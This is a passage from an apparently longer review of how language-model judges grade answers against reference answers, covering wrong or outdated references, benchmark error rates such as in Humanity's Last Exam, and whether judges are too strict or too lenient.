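But the paper's results for GPT-5 contradict the broader conclusion. Across all four datasets and both kinds of swap, its largest gap was 2.8 points, while GPT-4o's ranged from 8.4 to 48.7. On the random SciQ swaps, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Reasoning wasn't sufficient, since the 4B reasoning model still had a gap of 40 points on those swaps, and GPT-4o did worse when asked to reason. Perhaps a judge needs to be both capable and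 trained to reason. The experiment included only three judges with reasoning training, too few to separate its effect from that of capability, but the results give little reason to think that the problem is a permanent limitation of language models.

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on judges newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, they had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. Three people had marked the same answers, and their majority mark served as the standard. The judges worked without a solution, with the official solution, or with a solution the researchers had deliberately made wrong, for example by flipping a sign or making a number ten times too large.

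Every judge graded less accurately with a false solution than with no solution at all. The average error, as a fraction of the marks available, was 0.07 to 0.11 with the official solution, 0.09 to 0.19 with none and 0.22 to 0.38 with a false one. On the 652 answers that human markers gave full marks, judges given a false solution took away about 29% to 60% of the marks, depending on the judge. A judge that always followed the reference would have taken away nearly all of them, so these judges followed it only part of the time.

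These judges seem to follow the reference less closely than GPT-5 did on short facts, but the tests differ too much to compare directly. The physics prompt instructed the judge to be strict about the model solution but also to credit an alternative method "if it is clearly correct", which leaves some room to overrule the solution. It also required a mark without written reasoning first. And a judge can check a calculation by redoing it, which it can't do with a goalkeeper's name.

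The most recent evidence comes from *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 graded 4,530 answers about perovskite solar cells. A program computed the reference answers from 45,441 device records. They include medians and counts over many papers, which a model is unlikely to have memorized. The judge's verdicts matched the program's on 99.4% of answers with the reference and 84.9% without it. The judge rejected 30.7% of the correct answers without the reference but only 2.3% with it, so it usually followed the reference even when it would otherwise have rejected the answer. However, every reference was correct, and the judge probably had little prior knowledge of such figures. The study therefore shows that a current judge follows a correct reference in an unfamiliar area, but not what it does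 with a false reference on a familiar subject.

### The four cases

The two wrong-reference studies disagree about what counts as a failure. In *Judging Against the Reference*, a judge fails when it departs from a false reference. For Yeadon and colleagues, it fails when it defers to one. Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different things that a verdict is supposed to establish. The possibilities are these:

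| | Judge obeys the reference | Judge overrides the reference |
|---|---|---|
| **Reference is right** | The verdict is true | The verdict is false, because the judge is mistaken |
| **Reference is wrong** | The verdict is false, but predictable | The verdict is true if the judge has the facts right, but depends on what that judge knows |

Following the reference is clearly better when it is right, but the choice is harder when it is wrong. In the earlier test with five false references in 100, a judge that always follows the reference gives 95% to a model that gets every fact right and 100% to a model that shares the references' five errors. A judge that correctly overrides the five false references gives them 100% and 95%, which ranks them correctly. A judge that accepts only answers that are both true and match the reference gives both models 95%, and a judge that accepts answers meeting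 either condition gives both 100%.

Real judges fall in between. Suppose that GPT-4o grades the other 95 answers correctly and treats the five false references as it treated the plausible swaps on SciQ, where it passed 6.3% of the true answers and 60.5% of the false answers that matched the reference. On average, the accurate model would score 95.3% and its rival 98.0%. GPT-4o's use of its own knowledge would take two points off the rival's undeserved score but add only 0.3 points to the accurate model's, which would still be lower.

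Overriding references also makes the score harder to interpret. If the judge always follows the references, every model is graded against the same false ones, and once someone finds them, the evaluators can correct them and work out how they affected each score. If the judge overrides some of them, the scores also depend on its own knowledge and how confident it is in each fact. A new judge could then change the scores even if the questions, references and answers stayed the same.

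Whether overriding improves the verdicts on balance depends on who is more often wrong. Suppose that a share w of the references is wrong, that the judge is wrong about a share b of the questions, and that these errors are unrelated. When exactly one of them is wrong, the chance that it is the reference is

w(1 − b) / [w(1 − b) + b(1 − w)]

If 3% of references are wrong, roughly the estimate for SimpleQA, and the judge is wrong about 10% of the questions, then the judge has a 22% chance of being right when it disagrees with the reference. If the judge is wrong about only 1% of the questions, the chance rises to 75% and overruling the reference becomes the better policy. If it is wrong about 40%, as even good models may be on a hard test, the chance falls to about 4%. Overruling is therefore most defensible on easy questions and least defensible on the hard ones that best distinguish strong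 models. A judge that overrules the reference only when it is very sure would do better than these figures, provided that its confidence is justified.

### Prompts that allow overriding

Some evaluators explicitly let the judge overrule the reference. The grading prompt in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) has a "World Knowledge Override" rule that lets the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pass an answer that conflicts with the reference if the answer is true, widely accepted and specific enough. In the paper's example, the question is who is considered the primary inventor of the telephone and the reference is Alexander Graham Bell, but the judge may accept Antonio Meucci if its knowledge strongly supports him. The prompt describes this as "a high bar".

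The rule is awkward in this example because the question asks whom people consider the inventor, so a judge that knows more about Meucci might still be wrong to accept him. The rule also works only in the answer's favor. A separate rule tells the judge to fail factually incorrect answers, which leaves it unclear how the judge should grade an answer that repeats a false reference. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of facts in long ones, but those rates cover all its verdicts and don't show whether it used the override well.

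Other prompts create the conflict without mentioning it. Zhang and colleagues used a prompt for mathematics answers that has the judge decide whether an answer is "scientifically correct and equivalent to the reference answer". When the reference is false, no answer can meet both conditions, so a judge that took the wording literally would mark every answer wrong, much as GPT-4o did on SciQ.

A judge may also have a good reason to override the reference without permission. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which was meant to ask who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate said it took this as a question about the characters and correctly replied that they have no names. The judge passed the answer although it did not match the reference. The paper counts the verdict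 as an error but admits that the answer is hard to fault.

Forbidding all overrides also has a drawback. Feng and colleagues found that judges with only the references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Evaluators could use both the reference and the judge's own knowledge by having the judge note errors in the reference without letting them change the grade, as Krumdick and colleagues asked their human graders to do. The score would then always measure agreement with the reference, and evaluators could use the notes to decide which references to check.

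## Whether the reference answers are correct and complete

If faulty references are rare, it matters little how a judge treats them. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty, but researchers have found far more faults in some other tests. A reference answer can be wrong, outdated, incomplete or over-specific. The medical example in the table below comes from *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a corrected edition of a very hard exam for models. The other examples come from Feng and colleagues.

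| Fault | Question | Reference answer | Correct answer that a judge may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Where is the damage in a complete oculomotor palsy, which paralyzes most of the muscles that move the eye? | Reticular formation | Midbrain |
| Outdated | What is the largest city in Ohio? | Cleveland | Columbus |
| Incomplete | Where does a certain river begin and end? | Only where it ends | Both places |
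| Over-specific | Where in Australia does Dame Edna Everage come from? | Moonee Ponds | Melbourne |

Reference answers can be too specific or too vague. If the reference is "Moonee Ponds", a suburb of Melbourne, whether "Melbourne" is good enough depends on how exact an answer the question calls for. Haas and colleagues found some reference dates in SimpleQA that were more precise than the question required and others that were less precise.

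Wrong reference answers spread when researchers build new benchmarks from old ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces errors in later benchmarks back to MMLU-Pro and to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The makers of the later benchmarks treated the older labels as correct.

### Answers that have changed

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, compared the references in five older benchmarks with what they could find on the web in July 2025. A language model picked out the questions whose answers can change over time, and a search program looked for the current answers. One benchmark, SelfAware, still gave China as the world's most populous country, although India has overtaken it. The last column below multiplies the two before it:

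| Benchmark | Year | Questions whose answers can change | Share of those with an outdated reference | Outdated share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

These figures are probably too high. When people checked 105 of the answers the search program found, about 10% were wrong. The BoolQ figure is especially hard to believe because BoolQ's answers are all yes or no, and nearly two thirds of the changeable ones would have had to flip.

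Outdated reference answers hurt the most up-to-date models most. GPT-4o-mini gave up-to-date answers more often than the other seven models on every benchmark, and on four of the five it also most often gave up-to-date answers that conflicted with the reference. On TruthfulQA, it did so on about 4.5% of all questions.

### True answers marked wrong

Feng and colleagues measured how often the four kinds of faulty reference lead to a wrong mark. They used EVOUNA, a public collection of answers that five systems gave to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Each answer already has a mark based on a list of references. They drew 998 answers to questions they had not used before, about half marked correct and half incorrect, and had people label 400 of the answers for factual accuracy.

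Two annotators labelled each answer without seeing the references. They looked up the facts themselves and were not allowed to use language models. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.74, and a third person settled the 44 disagreements. The final labels were 272 correct, 112 incorrect, and 16 refusals or impossible to decide. The 400 answers included every one on which the researchers' own grader disagreed with a judge that used only the references, so the researchers weighted the labels to represent all 998 answers.

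By this estimate, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked correct are factually wrong. The 30% applies only to answers marked incorrect, so it affects a score more when there are more of them. If both rates held for a model that scored 50%, its true accuracy would be 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 63%. For a model that scored 80%, it would be about 83%.

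Such one-sided errors can also distort decisions based on the marks. In an earlier test on 141 answers, exact matching marked 48 of the 115 correct answers wrong but none of the 26 wrong answers correct. Feng and colleagues used marks of this kind to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence. These rules made the model far too cautious. If it gave only answers in which it had at least 80% confidence, it would withhold 57 more correct answers per 100, and only 8 more wrong ones, than with its original confidence. On new questions the harm was much smaller and may have been due to chance.

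### FactForm, a grader that looks for other evidence

Feng and colleagues then built a grader, FactForm, that accepts an answer if it matches a reference but looks for other evidence if it doesn't. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. It then condenses the most relevant passages into a note of at most six sentences, or reports that they don't settle the question. It never sees the candidate answer, so a wrong answer can't steer the search towards pages that seem to support it.
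2. The judge decides whether the candidate answer commits to one claim. An answer that commits to nothing scores 0, and one that offers several possibilities scores 0.25.
3. The judge compares a single claim with the references. If the claim means the same as a reference, or is more specific and consistent with it, the answer scores 1 whatever the note says.
4. If there is no match, the judge turns to the note. The answer scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If the note doesn't settle the matter, an answer that is merely less precise than the reference scores 0.85, and one that gives only some of the items requested scores 0.6. For an answer that differs altogether, the judge falls back on its own knowledge and gives 0.75 for correct, 0.5 for unsure or 0 for incorrect.
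5. If the answer also contains a false statement about the very thing the question asks, a program cuts the score to a quarter, even after a match.

The judge also estimates h, the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. The final score is 0.9B + 0.1h, where B is the score from these steps.

The answer "Columbus" doesn't match the reference, "Cleveland", but the note supports it, so FactForm gave it 1.00. A judge with only the references gave it 0. FactForm can also accept a wrong answer when the note is loosely worded. One question asked which number on the Beaufort wind scale corresponds to a gale. The reference is 8, but the note loosely described gales as covering forces 8 and 9, and FactForm scored the wrong answer "9" at 0.98.

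The researchers compared FactForm with three judges that saw only the references. One chose among five grades, one gave any score from 0 to 1, and one marked answers right or wrong. All four used the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Since some of the scores are fractions, the lenient error here is the average score given to wrong answers, and the strict error is the average amount by which correct answers fell short of 1. The balanced error is the mean of the two:

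| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only, five grades | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| References only, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| References only, right or wrong | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm did better only because it passed more correct answers. It was no better at catching wrong ones, and clearly worse at this than the judge that marked answers right or wrong. Without the Wikipedia notes, FactForm's balanced error rose only to 0.087, so the notes explain only part of the improvement. Much of the rest probably comes from letting the judge use its own knowledge when an answer doesn't match the reference, a limited form of the overriding that some grading prompts allow.

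The evidence comes from short general-knowledge questions in English, on topics that Wikipedia covers well. The candidate answers come from old systems, the newest being GPT-4 and New Bing from 2023, and mistakes by current models may be harder to spot. The annotators often disagreed on the 167 answers that divided the graders (kappa 0.50), so part of FactForm's measured advantage depends on debatable judgments.

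FactForm's advantage may also depend on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 on the 285 labelled answers that every grader scored, against 0.050 to 0.051 for the judges that used only references, although these differences may be due to chance. Even with DeepSeek, the simple right-or-wrong judge did better than FactForm on the answers that EVOUNA marks correct (0.192 against 0.244). Where the references are complete and current, FactForm is probably not worth its price, which is about four times that of a judge that uses only references.

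### Why hard tests collect faulty references

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a test of 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts in over a hundred subjects. To keep the test hard, the organizers wanted only questions that leading models failed. This filter also favors questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong.

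Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. If 3% of the attempts, or 2,100, had wrong references and all of these passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions, but the organizers did not expect them to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

The organizers later had experts audit samples of the questions and estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public reference answers. The figure was about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, which the organizers examined separately after an outside audit by the research organization FutureHouse. That 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count as disagreement. Some of the dissenting experts were mistaken, so these figures are not exactly error rates. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the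 answer with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

SimpleQA seems to show the same effect. Haas and colleagues cut the test down, favoring questions that leading models answered incorrectly. When they then looked for conflicting sources, they removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, compared with the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated for the whole benchmark.

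### What faulty references do to a score

Suppose that a judge always follows the references, that a share w of them is wrong, and that a model answers a share a of the other questions correctly. Let q be the share of the wrong-reference questions on which the model happens to give the same false answer as the reference. The measured score is then

score = a(1 − w) + wq

If a model's true accuracy is 80% and 18% of a test's reference answers are wrong, its score falls to 0.80 × 0.82 = 65.6% when none of its answers match a wrong reference. If the model is also right on 80% of the questions with wrong references, and all its errors there match the reference, then q, the share of those questions where it matches the wrong reference, is 0.2 and the score is 0.656 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 69.2%.

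Faulty references also shrink the differences between models, as a judge's errors do. If 18% of the references are wrong and neither model repeats the false answers, a true gap of 20 points becomes 16.4. The models' ranking stays the same, but comparisons between fields can be badly misleading. A model that is 80% accurate in two fields would score 77.6% in one field if 3% of its references are wrong, and 65.6% in the other if 18% are.

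### Re-examining Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, re-examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first checked each question, its answer and the published explanation. Several models then each attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts weighed all the evidence. They kept 668 questions unchanged.

For questions that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and models proposed more. In-house experts chose among these proposals or combined them, and approved 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge or sources to settle them.

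This doesn't mean that 1,143 references were wrong, because some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect grading. The researchers report accuracy on the whole test and, separately, on the questions where they had changed the wording or the answer, in both cases leaving out questions with images:

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
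|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The corrections raised every model's score. Zhai and colleagues put the overall gain at 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek gained 11.5. For most of the models, the gain on the whole test was about 26% of the gain on the changed questions. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, roughly a quarter of the test had a fault in the question or the answer. The corrections broke the tie at 30.0% but did not otherwise change the order of the models.

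The breakdown by field covers only the questions that failed the first check, so its percentages don't apply to all the questions. Among those that failed, the experts judged 38.2% of the answers in biology and medicine wrong, and 36.8% in mathematics. In the humanities and social sciences, they confirmed fewer than 30% of the answers as valid and rated most of the rest uncertain rather than wrong. Results in physics and engineering were similar.

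Zhai and colleagues limited their repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answers reliably. For fields such as law and history, the study mostly shows that the checkers couldn't tell whether the references were correct. Fewer references were shown to be wrong in the humanities than in biology, but we can't conclude from this that the humanities references are sounder.

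### Whether model-assisted corrections favor models

Models helped with the corrections, which could have biased the new references towards answers that models tend to give. Suspiciously, after the corrections, all seven models did better on the changed questions than on the test as a whole. Grok 4.1, for example, scored 43.1% on the changed questions and 29.0% overall.

But the original filter could produce the same pattern. An easy question can get into a hard test because its reference answer is wrong, and it should be easier than the rest once someone corrects that answer. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, doesn't seem to have gained an unfair advantage, since it improved by 8.2 points, less than four of the other six models did. The corrected references could still favour mistakes that models from different companies share.

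In an experiment reported in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists with PhD-level training checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. Among these claims, the researchers had hidden some whose correct verdict they already knew. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after they reviewed one AI system's verdicts and evidence, and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger systems.

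In the first of these rounds, the system helped specialists correct a wrong verdict on 22.4% of the hidden claims and led them to abandon a correct one on 2.8%. This is encouraging, but the specialists were right and the system wrong at first on only 16.1% of the claims, so the system misled them in about one in six of those cases. On another 11.2%, both were wrong at first, and the specialists corrected none of these mistakes. The hidden claims were also unusual, because the researchers had made about four fifths of them by inserting errors into real sentences. Huang and colleagues warn that repeated revisions can slowly fit a benchmark to the reasoning style of the models that help revise it.

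Other teams have taken precautions that would help here. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) corrects two sets of translations from English into formal logic, and its annotators worked without seeing the answers of the models under test. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a model-assisted revision of a test of medical calculations. Three physicians recalculated the 50 answers on which the original and revised references differed most, without seeing either reference. A similar blind check on a sample of the revised exam questions would show whether the new answers are biased towards those of the models.

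Agreement among models is a poor substitute for such a check. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged questions where at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the reference. GPT-5.4 then checked flagged questions against authoritative sources and found the reference wrong in only 23.8% of them. This method also misses reference errors that most models share.

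## Whether judges are too strict or too lenient

Incomplete references mostly make judges too strict. Among 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used to develop their grader, a judge that marked answers right or wrong using only the references wrongly failed 66 and wrongly passed 5. Researchers disagree about whether judges are too strict or too lenient when the references are sound. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* failed about one good answer in seven, whereas the judges in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) typically passed more than three quarters of the bad answers. Both findings are probably right, because the judges worked under very different conditions.

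### Strict marking in fire-safety law

*Beyond Case Law* tests models on South Korean fire-safety regulations. The questions came from a public petition website, and the National Fire Agency's official replies serve as references. GPT-4o wrote the answers and also judged them. The two researchers who checked its verdicts agreed well with each other (kappa 0.88). These are the shares of all the answers:

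| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| **Judge: wrong** | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge accepted 85% of the answers that people marked right (sensitivity, 61.2 / 72.0) and rejected 97% of those that people marked wrong (specificity, 27.1 / 28.0). It wrongly rejected twelve answers for every one it wrongly accepted, which explains why its score was 9.9 points lower than the people's. People had marked more than a quarter of the answers it rejected as right. If GPT-4o favored its own answers, its strictness outweighed the favoritism.

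The prompt probably explains much of this. To pass, an answer had to be factually correct and "sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and a true answer can fail the second condition. For instance, according to one official reply, corridors, toilets and stairs don't count towards a sports facility's floor area if walls of a fire-resistant material enclose them from floor to ceiling. An answer that didn't mention the walls would be consistent with this reply but less specific.

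In one place, the paper gives this kind of answer as its example of a strict error. But in its analysis of individual cases, it attributes most strict errors to the opposite problem, where the official reply is short and the model's answer is more detailed. The one case it prints is of this kind. Somebody asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp can do without fire detectors. The official reply was that the ramp may fall under an exemption for places with outside air flowing through, such as barns, and that the local fire station could advise. GPT-4o listed eight exemptions from the technical standard, including the one for barns. The human graders passed this answer, but the judge failed it. There was some reason to fail it, since the list also covers bathrooms and foundries and doesn't single out the exemption that applies to a ramp.

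The judge was also sometimes lenient toward vague answers. In one case, a military unit didn't know what date its inspection deadline was counted from. The official reply was to ask the Ministry of National Defense, but GPT-4o suggested checking the regulations or asking the fire service. The judge passed GPT-4o's answer, although the human graders failed it.

### Lenient marking without a reference

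Without a reference, a judge can find only errors that are visible in the answer or that conflict with what it learned in training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages on the subject and replied that they didn't settle the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

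In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found the same tendency in three languages. Without a reference, their judges passed too many wrong answers. Adding one changed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes mostly agreed with human marks. Scores on a scale have a similar problem. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), the ratings of 12 judges bunched near the top because most answers look good in isolation.

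Jain and colleagues also tested judges without reference answers. Fourteen models checked feedback that six models had written on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts had marked each comment as valid or invalid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern the researchers call "agreeableness bias".

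A judge that is too lenient can still agree with the experts on most comments, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid comments and caught 25% of the invalid ones would agree with the experts on 0.925 × 96% + 0.075 × 25% = 90.7% of the comments. A judge that accepted every comment would agree on 92.5%. A majority vote of the 14 judges was also too lenient, catching only 19.2% of the invalid comments.

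Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones. At those rates, it would give a model with 92.5% valid comments a score of about 81%, while the more lenient judge would give it 94%. The judge that caught the most errors would therefore give the less accurate score. The largest error any judge made in scoring the six models was also on the strict side, with a score of 75.2% for a model the experts scored at 92.8%.

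This evidence comes from one task and models that are now old. Han and colleagues found, using questions about solar cells, that a missing reference doesn't make every judge lenient. Without a reference, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 30.7% of the correct answers and passed only 11.1% of the wrong ones. Two small judges were much more lenient. Qwen3-14B passed 45.7% of the wrong answers and Qwen3-8B passed 58.0%. Both ranked a system that answered from memory as the best of six, although only 4.2% of its answers were right.

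Without the reference, Opus passed 46.6% of the wrong answers from a system that queried a database, but only 6% to 11% of those from systems that searched the text of papers, perhaps because a wrong figure from a database query looks more credible. With the reference, it passed 0.8% of the wrong database answers.

### When a strict judge gives too high a score

Since an imperfect judge overstates low accuracy, even a judge that is more strict than lenient can give a weak model too high a score. To find where this happens, let s be the share of correct answers that the judge fails, l the share of wrong answers that it passes, and a the model's true accuracy. Then

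score − a = (1 − a)l − as

A judge's score is too high whenever a, the share of answers that are correct, is below l / (l + s), where l is the share of wrong answers the judge passes and s is the share of correct answers it fails. With the reference, Qwen3-14B failed 16.6% of the correct solar-cell answers and passed 10.3% of the wrong ones, so it looks strict. But only 20.4% of the answers were correct. The lenient errors added 0.796 × 10.3 = 8.2 percentage points to the score and the strict errors removed 0.204 × 16.6 = 3.4, so the judge reported 25.2%.

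The table gives the turning point for several judges, assuming that their error rates stay the same from one model to the next:

| Judge | Correct answers failed | Wrong answers passed | Score is too high if true accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fire safety, with reference | 15.0% | 3.2% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, solar cells, no reference | 30.7% | 11.1% | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B, solar cells, with reference | 16.6% | 10.3% | 38% |
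| Gemini 2.5 Pro, code feedback, no reference | 16.2% | 46.5% | 74% |
| Judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity | 4.0% | 75.0% | 95% |

The fire-safety judge would underrate almost any useful model, and the agreeable judge in the last row would overrate all but the best. A claim that a judge "inflates scores" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how accurate the graded models were.

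### What the instructions demand

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, varied the instructions while keeping the references and answers the same. They gave ten recent judges 600 answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Each judge used a minimal prompt, a short one with four examples, and a long one with detailed rules and 14 examples. It did this at two levels of reasoning effort, which made no clear difference. That makes 12,000 verdicts per prompt. The numbers of lenient and strict errors below follow from the published totals and percentages:

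| Prompt | Accuracy | Lenient errors | Strict errors | Lenient share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 330 | 76 | 81.3% |
| Short | 96.8% | 283 | 103 | 73.3% |
| Long | 96.0% | 249 | 226 | 52.4% |

The long prompt hardly changed accuracy, but it tripled strict errors. It tells the judge to fail an answer for one critical error or one missing part, and to check that the reasoning is sound even when the final result matches the reference. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, strict errors rose from 9 to 56, while lenient errors stayed at 22.

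Judges may have made some of these strict errors by following their instructions. For most answers, the researchers took as correct the verdict that at least 90% of the judge and prompt combinations gave. An answer with the right result but faulty reasoning could therefore count as correct, even though the long prompt requires the judge to fail it. The researchers decided the correct verdicts for the other 47 answers by hand, and those answers accounted for about four fifths of all the errors.

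The lenient shares also need adjusting for the exam's difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, got about 40% of the original exam right. If roughly 60% of the answers here were also wrong, a judge equally likely to misgrade correct and wrong answers would be lenient in about 60% of its errors. Compared with that 60%, judges with the minimal prompt were clearly lenient, and judges with the long prompt were slightly strict.

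The choice of judge mattered even more than the prompt. Lenient errors made up 97% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors and 41% of GPT-5.6 Terra's. The Gemini judge may have favored answers from its own family of models, but the study can't confirm this because all the answers came from Gemini.

### The level of detail in short answers

For short facts, the same verdict can count as too strict in one study and correct in another. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests whether models can recall an answer when given its first token. The researchers checked the judge's verdicts by hand and disagreed with 14. In 13 of these, the judge had failed an answer they considered correct. Some of these answers gave only a year, and three contained extra names.

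The researchers counted the year-only answers as correct, whereas Thakur and colleagues count incomplete dates as wrong. The two studies agree more closely on answers that add information. Under their guidelines, Thakur and colleagues accept "December 20, in Paris" for "December 20", provided the extra information is not wrong.

This may partly explain why the two studies report opposite tendencies. Jain and colleagues credit Thakur and colleagues with an early observation of lenient judges. Thakur and colleagues' 13 judges had reference answers, so a reference did not prevent leniency, at least in the models of 2023 and 2024.

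A judge that is too strict can also distort a comparison. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, the judge underestimated accuracy by 6.3 points without the cue and 9.3 points with it, so the cue appeared to improve accuracy by 20.1 points instead of 23.1.

### Long answers and claims outside the reference

A long answer can be right on some points and wrong on others. One way to grade it is to have a judge give the whole answer one score. Another is to split the answer into claims and check each one. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, compared these methods on answers they had deliberately damaged.

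One test used 100 questions from Natural Questions with reference answers of 250 to 700 characters. A language model paraphrased each reference and then changed some of its facts in four rounds, each building on the last. This gave five versions of every answer, from fully correct to mostly wrong.

Six open-weight judges scored each version from 1 to 5, with the reference answer and a rubric in the prompt. They were Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B, Phi-4 14B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, which its developers trained specifically for grading.

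For claim-by-claim checking, the researchers used the tool RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini. It splits both the answer and the reference into claims, then calculates precision (the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports) and recall (the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers). The final score is F1, the harmonic mean of the two. A cheaper version uses a language model to split the text and a small specialized model to compare the claims.

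The table shows how closely the scores followed the damage. Pearson's correlation measures how steadily the scores fell, and Kendall's tau measures whether they put the versions in the right order. For both, −1 is perfect:

| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, range of six judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Whole answer, Llama 3.3 70B | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Claim by claim, Llama 3.3 70B and small model | −0.83 | −0.94 |
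| Claim by claim, Gemma 3 12B and small model | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claim by claim, RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |

The two Llama rows are the fairest comparison because the same language model appears in both. Prometheus 2's scores changed too little from one version of an answer to the next. It was often too strict with correct answers and too lenient with damaged ones.

The result has three limitations. The experiments come from a 2025 workshop paper and include no reasoning models, so current judges may do better. The test also suits claim counting, since each round changes a similar share of the facts. And many of the changes don't affect the answer to the question. For example, one question asks from whom the United States won its independence. The first three damaged versions change the date of the Declaration of Independence and other details but still mention British rule,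 so a judge that grades only the answer to the question should pass them. Only the last version changes "British" to "Spanish".

The damaged answers also make roughly the same number of claims as the references, whereas a real long answer often makes many more. Suppose a reference contains three claims, and an answer repeats all three and adds five others. The answer's recall is 1, its precision is 3/8 and its F1 is 0.55. The score is the same whether the five additions are true or false, because the reference supports none of them. Claim-by-claim checking against a short reference is therefore strict towards answers that add true claims.

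A judge that reads the whole answer lacks the same information. Even if its prompt includes an instruction to penalize false additions, it has to recognize them from its own knowledge.

Giving the judge the original source can fill this gap, but adding a reference may make the judge too strict again. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, judges looked for errors in summaries of news articles. More of their complaints were accurate when they were given the article, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. Perhaps the judges treated harmless differences between two good summaries as mistakes. In a separate experiment, telling the judge what requirements the output had to meet reduced false complaints more than any of the other three inputs did. So detailed instructions don't always make a judge stricter. Their effect probably depends on whether they clarify the task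 or add new reasons to fail an answer.

### What sets the direction

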